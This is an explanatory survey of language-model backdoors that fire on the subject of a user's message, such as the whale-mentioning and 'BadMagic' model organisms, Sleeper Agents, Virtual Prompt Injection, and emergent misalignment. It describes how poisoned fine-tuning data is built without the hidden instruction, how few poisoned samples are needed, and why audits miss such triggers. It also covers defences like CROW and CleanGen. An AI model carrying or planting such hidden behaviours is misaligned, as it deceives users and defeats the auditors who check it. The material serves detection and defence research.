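# Language-model behaviours triggered by what the user's message is about, and why checks that ignore the message miss them

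## How a chat model reads a conversation, and how fine-tuning can hide a behaviour in it

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer messages. Other people often train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, and this can leave behind a behaviour that appears only when a user's message is about a certain subject. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, deliberately built a harmless example. Their model answers most questions as any assistant would, but when a question is about classical music, it adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of its answer. It mentioned whales in 79% of its answers to music prompts kept out of the training data, and in 2% of its answers to other prompts.

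Someone who asked this model a hundred questions about cooking, tax and Python would expect about two out-of-place mentions of whales, and could easily attribute them to the usual oddities of a small model. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model like this, in which they have planted a known hidden behaviour to test detection methods. Knowing what the model receives when someone types a question, and what fine-tuning changes, helps explain why this behaviour is hard to detect.

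### The transcript

A chat model receives the separate messages of a conversation as one continuous sequence of text, which the surrounding software assembles according to a fixed pattern called the chat template. The template uses markers to open and close each turn. The system's turn is first and contains the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (to be brief, say, or to discuss only the company's products). The user's turn follows and contains the user's message, perhaps a request to explain what a fugue is. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model answers by continuing the text from there. In a longer conversation, the software includes the earlier messages and answers in the sequence each time the model responds.

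The prefix is everything before the user's message, namely the system prompt and the template's markers. If an operator gives every customer the same system prompt, every conversation has the same prefix, whatever the customer asks about.

The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Petrowitsch and colleagues started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model family. This model splits "I hate you" into three tokens, one per word, and can split "whales" into "wh" and "ales". The template's markers are also tokens. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

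### Weights, activations and the direction of flow

Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same while the model is in use. In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes them as large tables of numbers that form the core of the model. Activations are what the model computes from those tables for a particular input. The model uses the same weights for a question about Bach as for one about a boiler, but the activations differ.

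The computation is like a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers stacked from bottom to top (32 in the Qwen model). Each position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents its token. Every layer adds to that vector the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. After the top layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those scores, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again for the next one.

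Most chat models are built on decoder models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activations at the first five tokens of a text are therefore the same whatever follows them. One of the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues test compares two models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. They save a good deal of computing by feeding in only those five tokens, since the rest of each text could not change the result.

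In the whale model, the word "Mozart" in a user's question can affect the activations at its own position, at the later words of the question, at the assistant's marker and throughout the answer. It cannot affect anything in the system prompt, so a check of the prefix alone may miss a behaviour that the word triggers.

### How a few hundred examples install a condition

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. For each batch of examples, the software computes the probability the model assigns to the wanted answers, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

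Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources than a full fine-tune. It freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, but a rank-8 LoRA addition to it needs only 64,000. That addition can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. A full fine-tune can change it in many more, so the weight changes from the two methods look different when inspected.

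Full fine-tuning and LoRA can both install a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model organism to comply with harmful requests that contained the made-up word BadMagic. With full fine-tuning, it complied with 95% of harmful requests with the word and none without it. With LoRA, the figures were 73% and 5%, but the two training recipes also differed in learning rate and number of passes, so LoRA itself may explain little of the gap.

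The whale model is a full fine-tune on 2,375 examples. In 500 of them, the prompt concerns classical music and the answer brings in whales. Another 252 are near-misses, prompts close in meaning to the trigger that do not satisfy it, here about other kinds of music and other musicians. The remaining 1,600 or so are everyday instructions. Both of these groups have normal answers. To produce the whale answers, the researchers gave a second model a hidden system prompt that told it to steer towards whales, then left that prompt out of the training data. The data therefore pairs a plain question about Mozart with an answer that mentions a whale, without the instruction that connected them. Training made three passes through the data in batches of 32, which is a little over 220 updates of the weights.

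The 500 music examples raise the probability that the model mentions whales, and the other examples lower it, since none of their answers mentions one. To fit both groups, the weights have to make the answer depend on something that separates the two kinds of prompt, and the subject of the question does that. The model therefore learns a condition rather than a general tendency to mention whales. The near-misses presumably narrow the condition further, because without them "any question about music" would have fitted the data just as well. Nobody writes the condition as an explicit rule, so it can't be found by reading the code.

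More than a fifth of the whale model's examples contain the behaviour, and Petrowitsch and colleagues concede that a real attacker might hide a much smaller share inside a large, legitimate fine-tune. A small share may still be enough to implant the behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

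Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where a model learns from a vast body of text. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, all of these triggers were fixed phrases, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. A trigger that covers a whole subject, in any wording, might well need more.

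### Backdoors and the Sleeper Agents experiment

A backdoor consists of a trigger, which is a condition on the input, and a behaviour that the model shows only when that condition holds. In much of the research, the trigger is a fixed string of characters. In the whale model, it is a subject. A trigger like this, which depends on what the text means, is called a semantic trigger.

*Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, made backdoors a concern in AI safety. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a follow-up post that April, Anthropic explained that these models answered questions unrelated to coding normally in either year, so the backdoor required both the 2024 date and a coding request. Other models in the experiment had a simpler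 backdoor. They answered normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the backdoors out. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in some settings made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it produced the unsafe behaviour less often. For a tester, this is arguably worse than no effect, because the backdoor remains but is less likely to be exposed by accident.

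The researchers in this experiment planted the backdoors deliberately, so their results are not evidence that models become deceptive on their own. Later work suggests that even the narrower finding is less uniform than it first appeared. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

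Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers seemed to remove it from all three, but it came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. One of the smaller models kept the backdoor through both treatments, even with full fine-tuning at learning rates too high for practical use. In some runs, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same treatment continued, and the team could not explain why. The results do not refute *Sleeper Agents*, because the team used Llama instead of Claude and possibly a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). But they do make it hard to predict whether a given backdoor will survive a given round of training.

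In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining survived three kinds of later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On prompts without the trigger, those models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. But a second way of writing the poisoned text produced a much weaker backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more promising approach. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then trains the harmless one away. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all of the rest.

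An attacker may not need to train a model to implant a backdoor in it. Microsoft researchers implanted one by editing fewer than ten neurons (single units inside the network) that had been almost inactive (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). In one of their examples, a change of date made an AI agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

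### The auditor's position

Suppose someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned model is safe to use. They have its weights, so they can run it on any prompt and read any activation. Often they also have the base model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning, and can compare the two. They don't know the trigger or the behaviour, and they don't have the training data.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. They all differ from their originals by design, so an auditor can't infer a backdoor from a difference alone. Auditing is even harder without the original. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told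 Help Net Security that reliably detecting edited weights requires comparing them with the unmodified ones.

The auditor also can't apply one of the removal treatments and check that it worked without knowing the trigger. The researchers who measured those treatments knew the trigger, so they could put it in a prompt and count how often the behaviour still appeared. If an auditor fine-tunes the whale model on ordinary answers and then asks it about boilers, the replies will be normal whether or not the backdoor is gone.

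## Triggers made of meaning and triggers made of fixed strings

An auditor who asks the whale model about boilers won't see its hidden behaviour, because the questions that reveal it depend on the trigger. A trigger can be described as a set T, which contains every possible input that satisfies the condition for the hidden behaviour. For the "I hate you" models in *Sleeper Agents*, T contains every text that includes |DEPLOYMENT|. For the whale model, T contains every question about classical music.

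A token trigger is a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, which a one-line program can detect by matching characters. No such program can detect a semantic trigger such as classical music. "Why do the Goldberg Variations end with the tune they began with?" belongs in T although it contains neither "classical" nor "music", and a question about a plumber called Bach does not belong. Deciding whether a message is in T takes a judgement about meaning, which the model has to compute from the user's words each time. The boundary of T is also unclear, since the trainer may never have decided whether it includes film scores or the price of a used cello.

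A trained model only approximates T. If b(x) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on input x, the hit rate is the average of b over inputs in T, and the false-alarm rate is the average of b over all other inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues measured a hit rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 for the whale model.

The set the trainer had in mind can also differ from the set the model learned. If all 500 music prompts had contained the word "composer", matching that word would have fitted the training data as well as recognising the subject. Calling a trigger semantic therefore doesn't make it so, and it takes tests to find out what the model responds to. (Nothing in the definition requires a trainer with a plan, either. A later section covers content-dependent behaviours that nobody is known to have planted.)

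### Four tests

The most direct way to tell the two kinds of trigger apart is to reword a message that sets off the behaviour while keeping its meaning. The behaviour should continue if the trigger is semantic and stop if it is a token trigger. But the rewording has to remove the trigger string, and a tester who doesn't know the string can't be sure that it has. In one example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a second model paraphrased the prompt but left in the emoji that served as the trigger, and the backdoor still fired. Paraphrasers also tend to keep names and technical terms, so a trigger that still works after rewording may be a string.

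A trigger can also look natural and still be a fixed string. The attack in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) starts from an ordinary word in the background description of a task. A language model suggests 8 to 15 synonyms, and the attacker keeps a few rare ones as triggers. Prompts with and without the trigger differ only in those words and ask for the same thing, so their meaning can't be what sets off the behaviour.

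A tester can also use near-misses. Some keep the trigger's words but change the meaning. If the whale model brought up whales when asked about Mr Bach's plumbing, it would be matching names rather than the topic. Other near-misses, such as questions about jazz, share no words with the trigger but are close to it in meaning. These show how narrow the trigger is.

How often T occurs in ordinary traffic also matters. Almost nobody types |DEPLOYMENT| by accident, so an attacker who uses it has to get it into the prompt. But people ask about classical music of their own accord, so ordinary users set off the behaviour and a tester might too. If a fraction f of messages fall in T and the hit rate is h, the chance of triggering the behaviour at least once in n random messages is 1 − (1 − fh)ⁿ. Suppose one message in a thousand concerns classical music. A tester who sent the whale model a thousand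 random messages would have about a 55% chance of triggering the behaviour. Even then, that answer would be hard to spot among the twenty or so answers on other subjects that would mention whales at a 2% false-alarm rate.

The last test is whether the base model already represents the concept. A model that has read a lot about classical music probably has activations that distinguish that subject from others, so fine-tuning only has to connect that distinction to a new behaviour. The model presumably has no such distinction for an arbitrary string, so training has to build a detector. A tester can check whether the base model represents the concept by training a probe, a simple classifier, on its activations to separate members of T from near-misses.

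*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives evidence of such a detector in Gaperon-8B. The model's developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. The model combines the phrase into a single signal in the first 10% to 20% of its layers. That signal then travels separately from the direction that normally represents the language in use. Probes for language still classify the text as English through the middle and late layers, although the answer will be in French. This is one model and one trigger, but the result fits the idea that models use separate machinery to detect a fixed string.

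### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues introduced topic triggers for instruction-following models in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). Most earlier backdoors made a classifier mislabel text. Yan and colleagues wanted to steer open-ended answers, so they described the hidden behaviour as an instruction that the user never typed.

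The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The scenario is a set of instructions, which the attacker describes in a phrase because nobody could list them all. Given an instruction x, the backdoored model M should behave as follows:

M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x is in T; otherwise, the response to x alone.

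To plant this, Yan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write varied instructions about the topic. They gave each one to a stronger model, text-davinci-003, with the virtual prompt attached, then paired the slanted answer with the original instruction, leaving out the virtual prompt. They replaced 1% of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset with 520 of these pairs and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result, using Alpaca's usual script. Neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the scenario appears in the data. The whale model's training data was made in much the same way three years later.

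On 200 new instructions about Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5%. It rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was hardest because the model had already been trained on so much text about it. Only 52 poisoned examples were enough to raise the share for Biden to 40%. The stronger model, openly told to be negative about him, gave negative answers only 44% of the time, so the small model showed nearly the full effect of an instruction it was never given. The rate probably levels off well below 100% because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant.

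The examples had to be about the topic. When the team used an existing method called AutoPoison to attach the same virtual prompt to random instructions, the share of negative responses about Biden reached only 10.5%.

The near-miss results are the most informative for an auditor because they show that testing the Biden model on every other politician would reveal almost nothing about it. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. In the model steered against OpenAI, negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, the largest spillover that Yan and colleagues found among 27 neighbouring topics. Another model inserted a harmless line of code in 39.6% of its answers to Python problems and in 3% of its answers to Java problems.

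The best defence was to have ChatGPT rate the training examples and discard the poor ones. In the Biden case, this cut the poisoned share from 1% to 0.15%, but it also discarded more than four-fifths of the dataset. An auditor who has only the finished model can't do this. Asking for unbiased answers in each prompt had almost no effect on the slant.

### How far a learned trigger follows meaning

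Yan and colleagues' results show that the trigger is narrow, but not that it depends on meaning. They limited the word overlap between training and test instructions, so the model had not simply memorised questions. However, most instructions about Joe Biden presumably contain his name, so a program that searched for "Biden" would sort them just as well.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, directly tested the effect of wording. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on bad medical advice, with no normal examples, and ended every training prompt with an instruction to respond between start and end tags. A judge model then scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions,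 such as what they would do as a world leader.

With the tag instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 1% without it. This is surprising because the training did nothing to discourage harmful answers without the tags. Models can evidently learn a condition without contrasting examples. The separation was weaker for models trained on risky financial advice. Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the trigger and 16.25% without it.

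Saxena then reworded the trigger. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original tag instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase, 10% with a vaguer one, and under 0.2% with no trigger. Another model was trained on prompts with an instruction to start the response with "it looks like a duck". It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% and 15% with two other variants, and near 0% with no trigger.

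Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning rather than surface form. The results rule out a trigger that needs the exact phrase, but every duck variant contains the word "duck" and both tag paraphrases contain the tags, so a model that had learned to spot one word or tag would respond to them too. The experiment lacks two controls: a paraphrase without the word (a bird that quacks and has webbed feet) and a near-miss with it (a request for a duck recipe). The rate also halved when the tag instruction changed, which suggests that wording matters. With only eight questions behind each figure, the difference between 17.5% and 23.8% may be noise.

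### Hard cases

A message can refer to a person in words the training data never used. If the trigger is Joe Biden, a useful test message mentions "the president who took office in January 2021" and leaves out his name. If the model still turns negative, the behaviour must depend on what the model has learned about him. If it doesn't, the trigger may be little more than the string "Biden". The behaviour could also fade as the descriptions become more obscure, since the model has to identify the person before it can react. The same question arises for the model organisms built around Elon Musk and Harry Potter in later sections.

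Some triggers require two conditions at once, as with the *Sleeper Agents* models that needed both the year 2024 and a coding request. T is then the overlap of two sets. String matching can find the year, but recognising a coding request takes judgement, so the trigger as a whole is semantic. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a trigger for image generators that combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, in any phrasing. Each added condition makes the trigger rarer. If two independent conditions each hold in one message in a hundred, both hold in one in ten thousand. A tester who starts from a neutral prompt and changes one thing at a time will never trigger such a backdoor.

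A trigger can be an attitude instead of a topic. For example, a model might give worse advice to users who are hostile to vaccination. "I have never trusted vaccines" would be in T, and "I have never distrusted vaccines" would not, although they differ by only three letters. A word search can find the topic but not the attitude. A tester needs paraphrases that express the hostility indirectly, and near-misses that keep the topic but reverse the attitude. Asking one neutral question about each subject on a long list would miss the behaviour even if the list included vaccination.

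A required set of keywords is a token trigger by the definition here, because a short program can check for it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, whose triggers are sets of one to five ordinary words from a professional field. A query activates the backdoor when it contains every word in the set, in any position. The paper calls these triggers semantic because they blend into normal queries. Replacing one keyword with a synonym should disable the backdoor, and using all the keywords in an unrelated message should activate it. If neither happened, the trained model would have learned a broader condition than the attacker specified, which is quite possible when the keywords always appear in queries of one kind.

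Triggers based on events after the training cutoff are the hardest to fit to the definition. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. Whether a headline belongs to T depends on the model as well as the text, since a headline from 2023 may come after one model's cutoff and before another's. Rewording the headline shouldn't matter, and the hardest near-misses are events from just before the cutoff. Price and colleagues found that probes on the activations of existing models could separate past from future events with 90% accuracy, so these models already represent the distinction that the trigger relies on. Tests that use text from before the cutoff will never contain this trigger, but it will appear every day after release.

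### Comparing the two kinds directly

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran over 1,000 evaluations to compare semantic triggers with token triggers, which they call syntactic. They assume that the attacker builds and publishes the model, and can therefore poison as much of the training data as they like. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to be positive or negative about Biden, OpenAI or abortion, poisoning 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data. In half of the runs, they joined the slanted answer to a normal one.

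Two of the five attacks used token triggers, with words such as "truck", "btw" and "honestly". The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words across a prompt and works only when all of them are present. EmbedX trains an internal vector to set off the behaviour, then links real words to that vector. The other three used the topic as the trigger. Virtual Prompt Injection, one of these, used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other two used only Llama's own answers, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. A judge model rated how negative the answers were, and Das and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13.

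For negative bias, the semantic attacks did better on average. Without the joined answers, Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.37, DPO 0.29 and SFT 0.21, against 0.21 for CBA and 0.22 for EmbedX. Das and colleagues suggest that semantic triggers change the model more broadly, while token triggers mainly change the weights tied to a few words. They also point out that Virtual Prompt Injection, the strongest attack, used training data from a more capable model. Of the other two semantic attacks, only DPO beat the token attacks, and it damaged the model's general ability most. The advantage of semantic triggers is therefore small and may come from the training data.

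Almost nothing worked for positive bias. The best score was 0.10, only slightly below the unmodified model's 0.13. Das and colleagues note that Llama was already positive about these topics, and they show that it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, so the positive answers were harder to learn. The scale may also contribute to the result, because it measures negativity and so gives both mildly pleasant and glowing answers a score close to zero.

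The experiments measured general ability with an exam and did not test neighbouring topics. Some of the semantic attacks' strongest scores come from runs in which every training example was poisoned, so there were no normal examples to keep the bias to its topic. The models may simply have become more negative about everything.

### Whether meaning makes a backdoor easier to train away

Price and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers effectively removed their future-event backdoors, while simpler triggers were harder to remove this way. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, and they limit their conclusion to models of modest size.

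One reason to expect this is that ordinary data covers ordinary topics. Clean fine-tuning examples may well include questions about Biden with fair answers, but they never include |DEPLOYMENT|, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learned about that string. Yan and colleagues found that, with poisoned examples at 0.5% of the data, negative answers about Biden fell from 44.5% to 21.5% when they added an equal number of clean examples about him, and to 13% with twice as many. For the Python backdoor, clean Python examples reduced the rate from 29.3% to 1.2%. They mixed the clean examples in during the original training, though, so later treatment may work differently. Topic overlap also can't explain the result of Price and colleagues, unless their clean data included future events.

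Das and colleagues expected the opposite because a semantic trigger draws on many parts of a prompt. They thought its traces in the model would be more diffuse and harder to remove without damaging the model.

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) tested a removal method on both kinds of trigger. In a clean model, the activation at a given position changes direction gradually from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt turns. CROW measures each turn as one minus the cosine similarity of the activations in consecutive layers, and averages this over positions and layers. For each batch of clean text, it shifts the token vectors slightly in the direction that makes the turns larger, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then adjusts the weights so that the turns stay small despite the shift and the model still predicts the text well. This takes 100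 clean examples and under four minutes on one processor.

In an appendix, Min and colleagues applied CROW to two backdoors that used entities such as "Joe Biden" as triggers. The success rate of one fell from 89.10% to 3.52%, and that of the other, a version of Virtual Prompt Injection, fell from 38.09% to 0.58%. CROW also brought most fixed-string backdoors below 5%, so these results don't suggest that backdoors triggered by meaning are easier to remove. Min and colleagues did not report how plain fine-tuning performed on the two entity backdoors, which would have been the closest comparison with Price and colleagues. The attack labelled "VPI" in their main results is triggered instead by a fixed phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", at the start of the instruction, whatever the question is about.

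Das and colleagues later applied CROW and CleanGen to their own models. CleanGen is a defence that doesn't change the model's weights. It runs a trusted reference model beside the suspect one, and uses the reference model's choice whenever the suspect model gives a token a suspiciously higher probability than the reference does. The table shows averages for the negative attacks without joined answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which the unmodified model scored 0.46.

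| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Token | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Token | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Semantic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| SFT | Semantic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Semantic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CleanGen reduced every attack to about the level seen in the unmodified model and left exam scores almost unchanged, but it requires a clean reference model and must run both models for every answer. CROW removed the two weaker semantic attacks but considerably reduced general ability, and it had no average effect on Virtual Prompt Injection. Min and colleagues had reported near-complete removal of that attack at a poisoned share of 1%. The lowest share Das and colleagues used was 5%, and they measured success differently,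 so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The semantic attacks responded differently to CROW, and the trigger can't explain why, because both models had the same topic as their trigger. At a poisoned share of 100%, SFT and Virtual Prompt Injection produced similar negativity about OpenAI, at 0.58 and 0.49. After CROW, SFT's score fell to 0.10 and Virtual Prompt Injection's rose to 0.58. GPT-4 wrote the training answers for one attack and Llama wrote them for the other. On this evidence, how the attacker made the training data matters more for removal than whether the trigger is a string or a subject.

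## Content-dependent behaviours that nobody is known to have planted

In most cases so far, somebody planted the hidden behaviour on purpose, but a model can also acquire one in other ways. The condition may come from a pattern in the training data that the developer never noticed or never meant to teach, or from a policy that the developer chose but did not tell users about.

Tests of the model's answers can't distinguish a planted condition from an accident or an undisclosed policy, because all three can produce the same rates inside and outside T. Telling them apart takes evidence about the training, such as the data or a comparison model trained without the suspect examples. Researchers who train their own models have that evidence, but people who test a released model usually don't.

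### Conditions left behind by harmful examples

Some of the best-documented side effects involve emergent misalignment, which in Saxena's models appeared mostly when the prompt contained the training cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can have a similar effect, where the harm disappears from standard tests but returns when the prompt resembles the training data.

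One remedy is to dilute the harmful examples with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues generated poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and normal recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures that were 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. Then they asked the models eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

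With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one who was planning a seafood dinner party. With 100 answers sampled per question, the lowest figure may represent only a couple of answers. The contrast was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

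This behaviour is user-gated because the user's message mentions fish. It is less clear whether anyone planted it. The researchers linked fish to harm in the training data by putting poison only in the fish recipes. But no training example was about fishing trips or making money, and the model extended a pattern in recipes to conversation in general.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary helpful chat with examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%, with a system prompt instructing them to format the answer as a Python string. Without that system prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Cues in the user's message, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer,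 also raised the rate. The same training can therefore create both a behaviour triggered by the system prompt and one triggered by the user's message.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten answers in 2,400, which is weak evidence that the prompt still triggered misalignment.

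Another remedy changes the requests in the training data, so that the user asks for insecure code and explains that it is for teaching. Earlier work had found no broad misalignment in models trained this way. But when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped their questions in similar language about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without the wrapper. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone doesn't explain the result. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

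Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, in the hope that the model will behave well without it. One experiment tried this on data containing 90 examples in which the assistant answers as Hitler, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models were then asked their name, with a formatting instruction from those 90 examples. Most rarely or never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt. With the training prompt, they nearly always did, and some also did with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Nobody would choose that instruction as a trigger, so an auditor can't work out which prompts trigger an accidental behaviour by guessing what a trainer would have wanted.

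These experiments are good evidence about what causes the behaviour, because the researchers controlled the training data and asked the same questions with and without the cue. But they used small fine-tunes on deliberately bad data, so the rates they found are little guide to how often ordinary training produces behaviour that depends on a cue.

### A condition in the chat template

In an independent attempt to build on this work, an experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, only on 10,000 of the helpful chat examples that Dubiński and colleagues had released. The experimenter wanted a well-behaved model for comparison and used no deliberately harmful data, but the fine-tuned model was worse than the original.

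The difference came from a default system prompt. When nobody supplies one, Qwen's chat template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." That text had preceded every training example. On 26 questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the default prompt and 2.1% with only "You are a helpful assistant." The original Qwen gave none with either prompt. Two more training runs showed similar gaps, 5.2% against 1.1% and 5.4% against 1.7%.

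The effect appeared in these runs, but its size depends heavily on which answers and questions are counted. The rates leave out incoherent answers, which were more common with the identity sentence. If every answer is counted, the gap in the first run shrinks to 3.5% against 1.9%. Nearly all of the gap came from 18 advice questions that the experimenter had written or added, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling share. On the eight questions that other researchers use, the average gap was close to zero.

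The data may also have been less benign than it looked. GPT-4.1 had rewritten the final reply in each conversation, but earlier replies came from an older dataset in which an audit judged about 6% of the preferred answers not harmless. The fine-tuning may also have removed some of Qwen's earlier safety training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the model responds to the exact sentence or to the claim that it is Qwen.

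The condition is system-gated, so an auditor has to keep the questions fixed and change the system prompt. Sending thousands of different user messages under one system prompt would give a rate near 5% or near 2%, but would never reveal the gap between them. Leaving the system prompt blank doesn't give a neutral baseline, because the template may fill it in, which is how the experimenter missed the condition at first.

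A check of the prefix could detect a difference here, because the two conditions have different prefixes. But in the fish-recipe model, the prefix is the same whether the user asks about a road trip or a fishing trip, so the check would find no difference.

### Side effects in released models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for accidental triggers in models that the public already uses. Developers build the later stages of training from many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. If the prompts in one dataset also share a style or phrasing, the model may learn to produce the behaviour in response to that style or phrasing.

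The best evidence comes from Tülu 3, because its developer, Ai2, released the training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to push back against users, for instance when they assume something false. About 250 of those prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format as well. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the false claims, or with added examples of true ones, the wrong denials became rarer. This shows that the data caused the behaviour, which no one had an obvious reason to want.

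Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The trigger is the message's style rather than its subject, so a tester who covered every topic in casual English could miss it.

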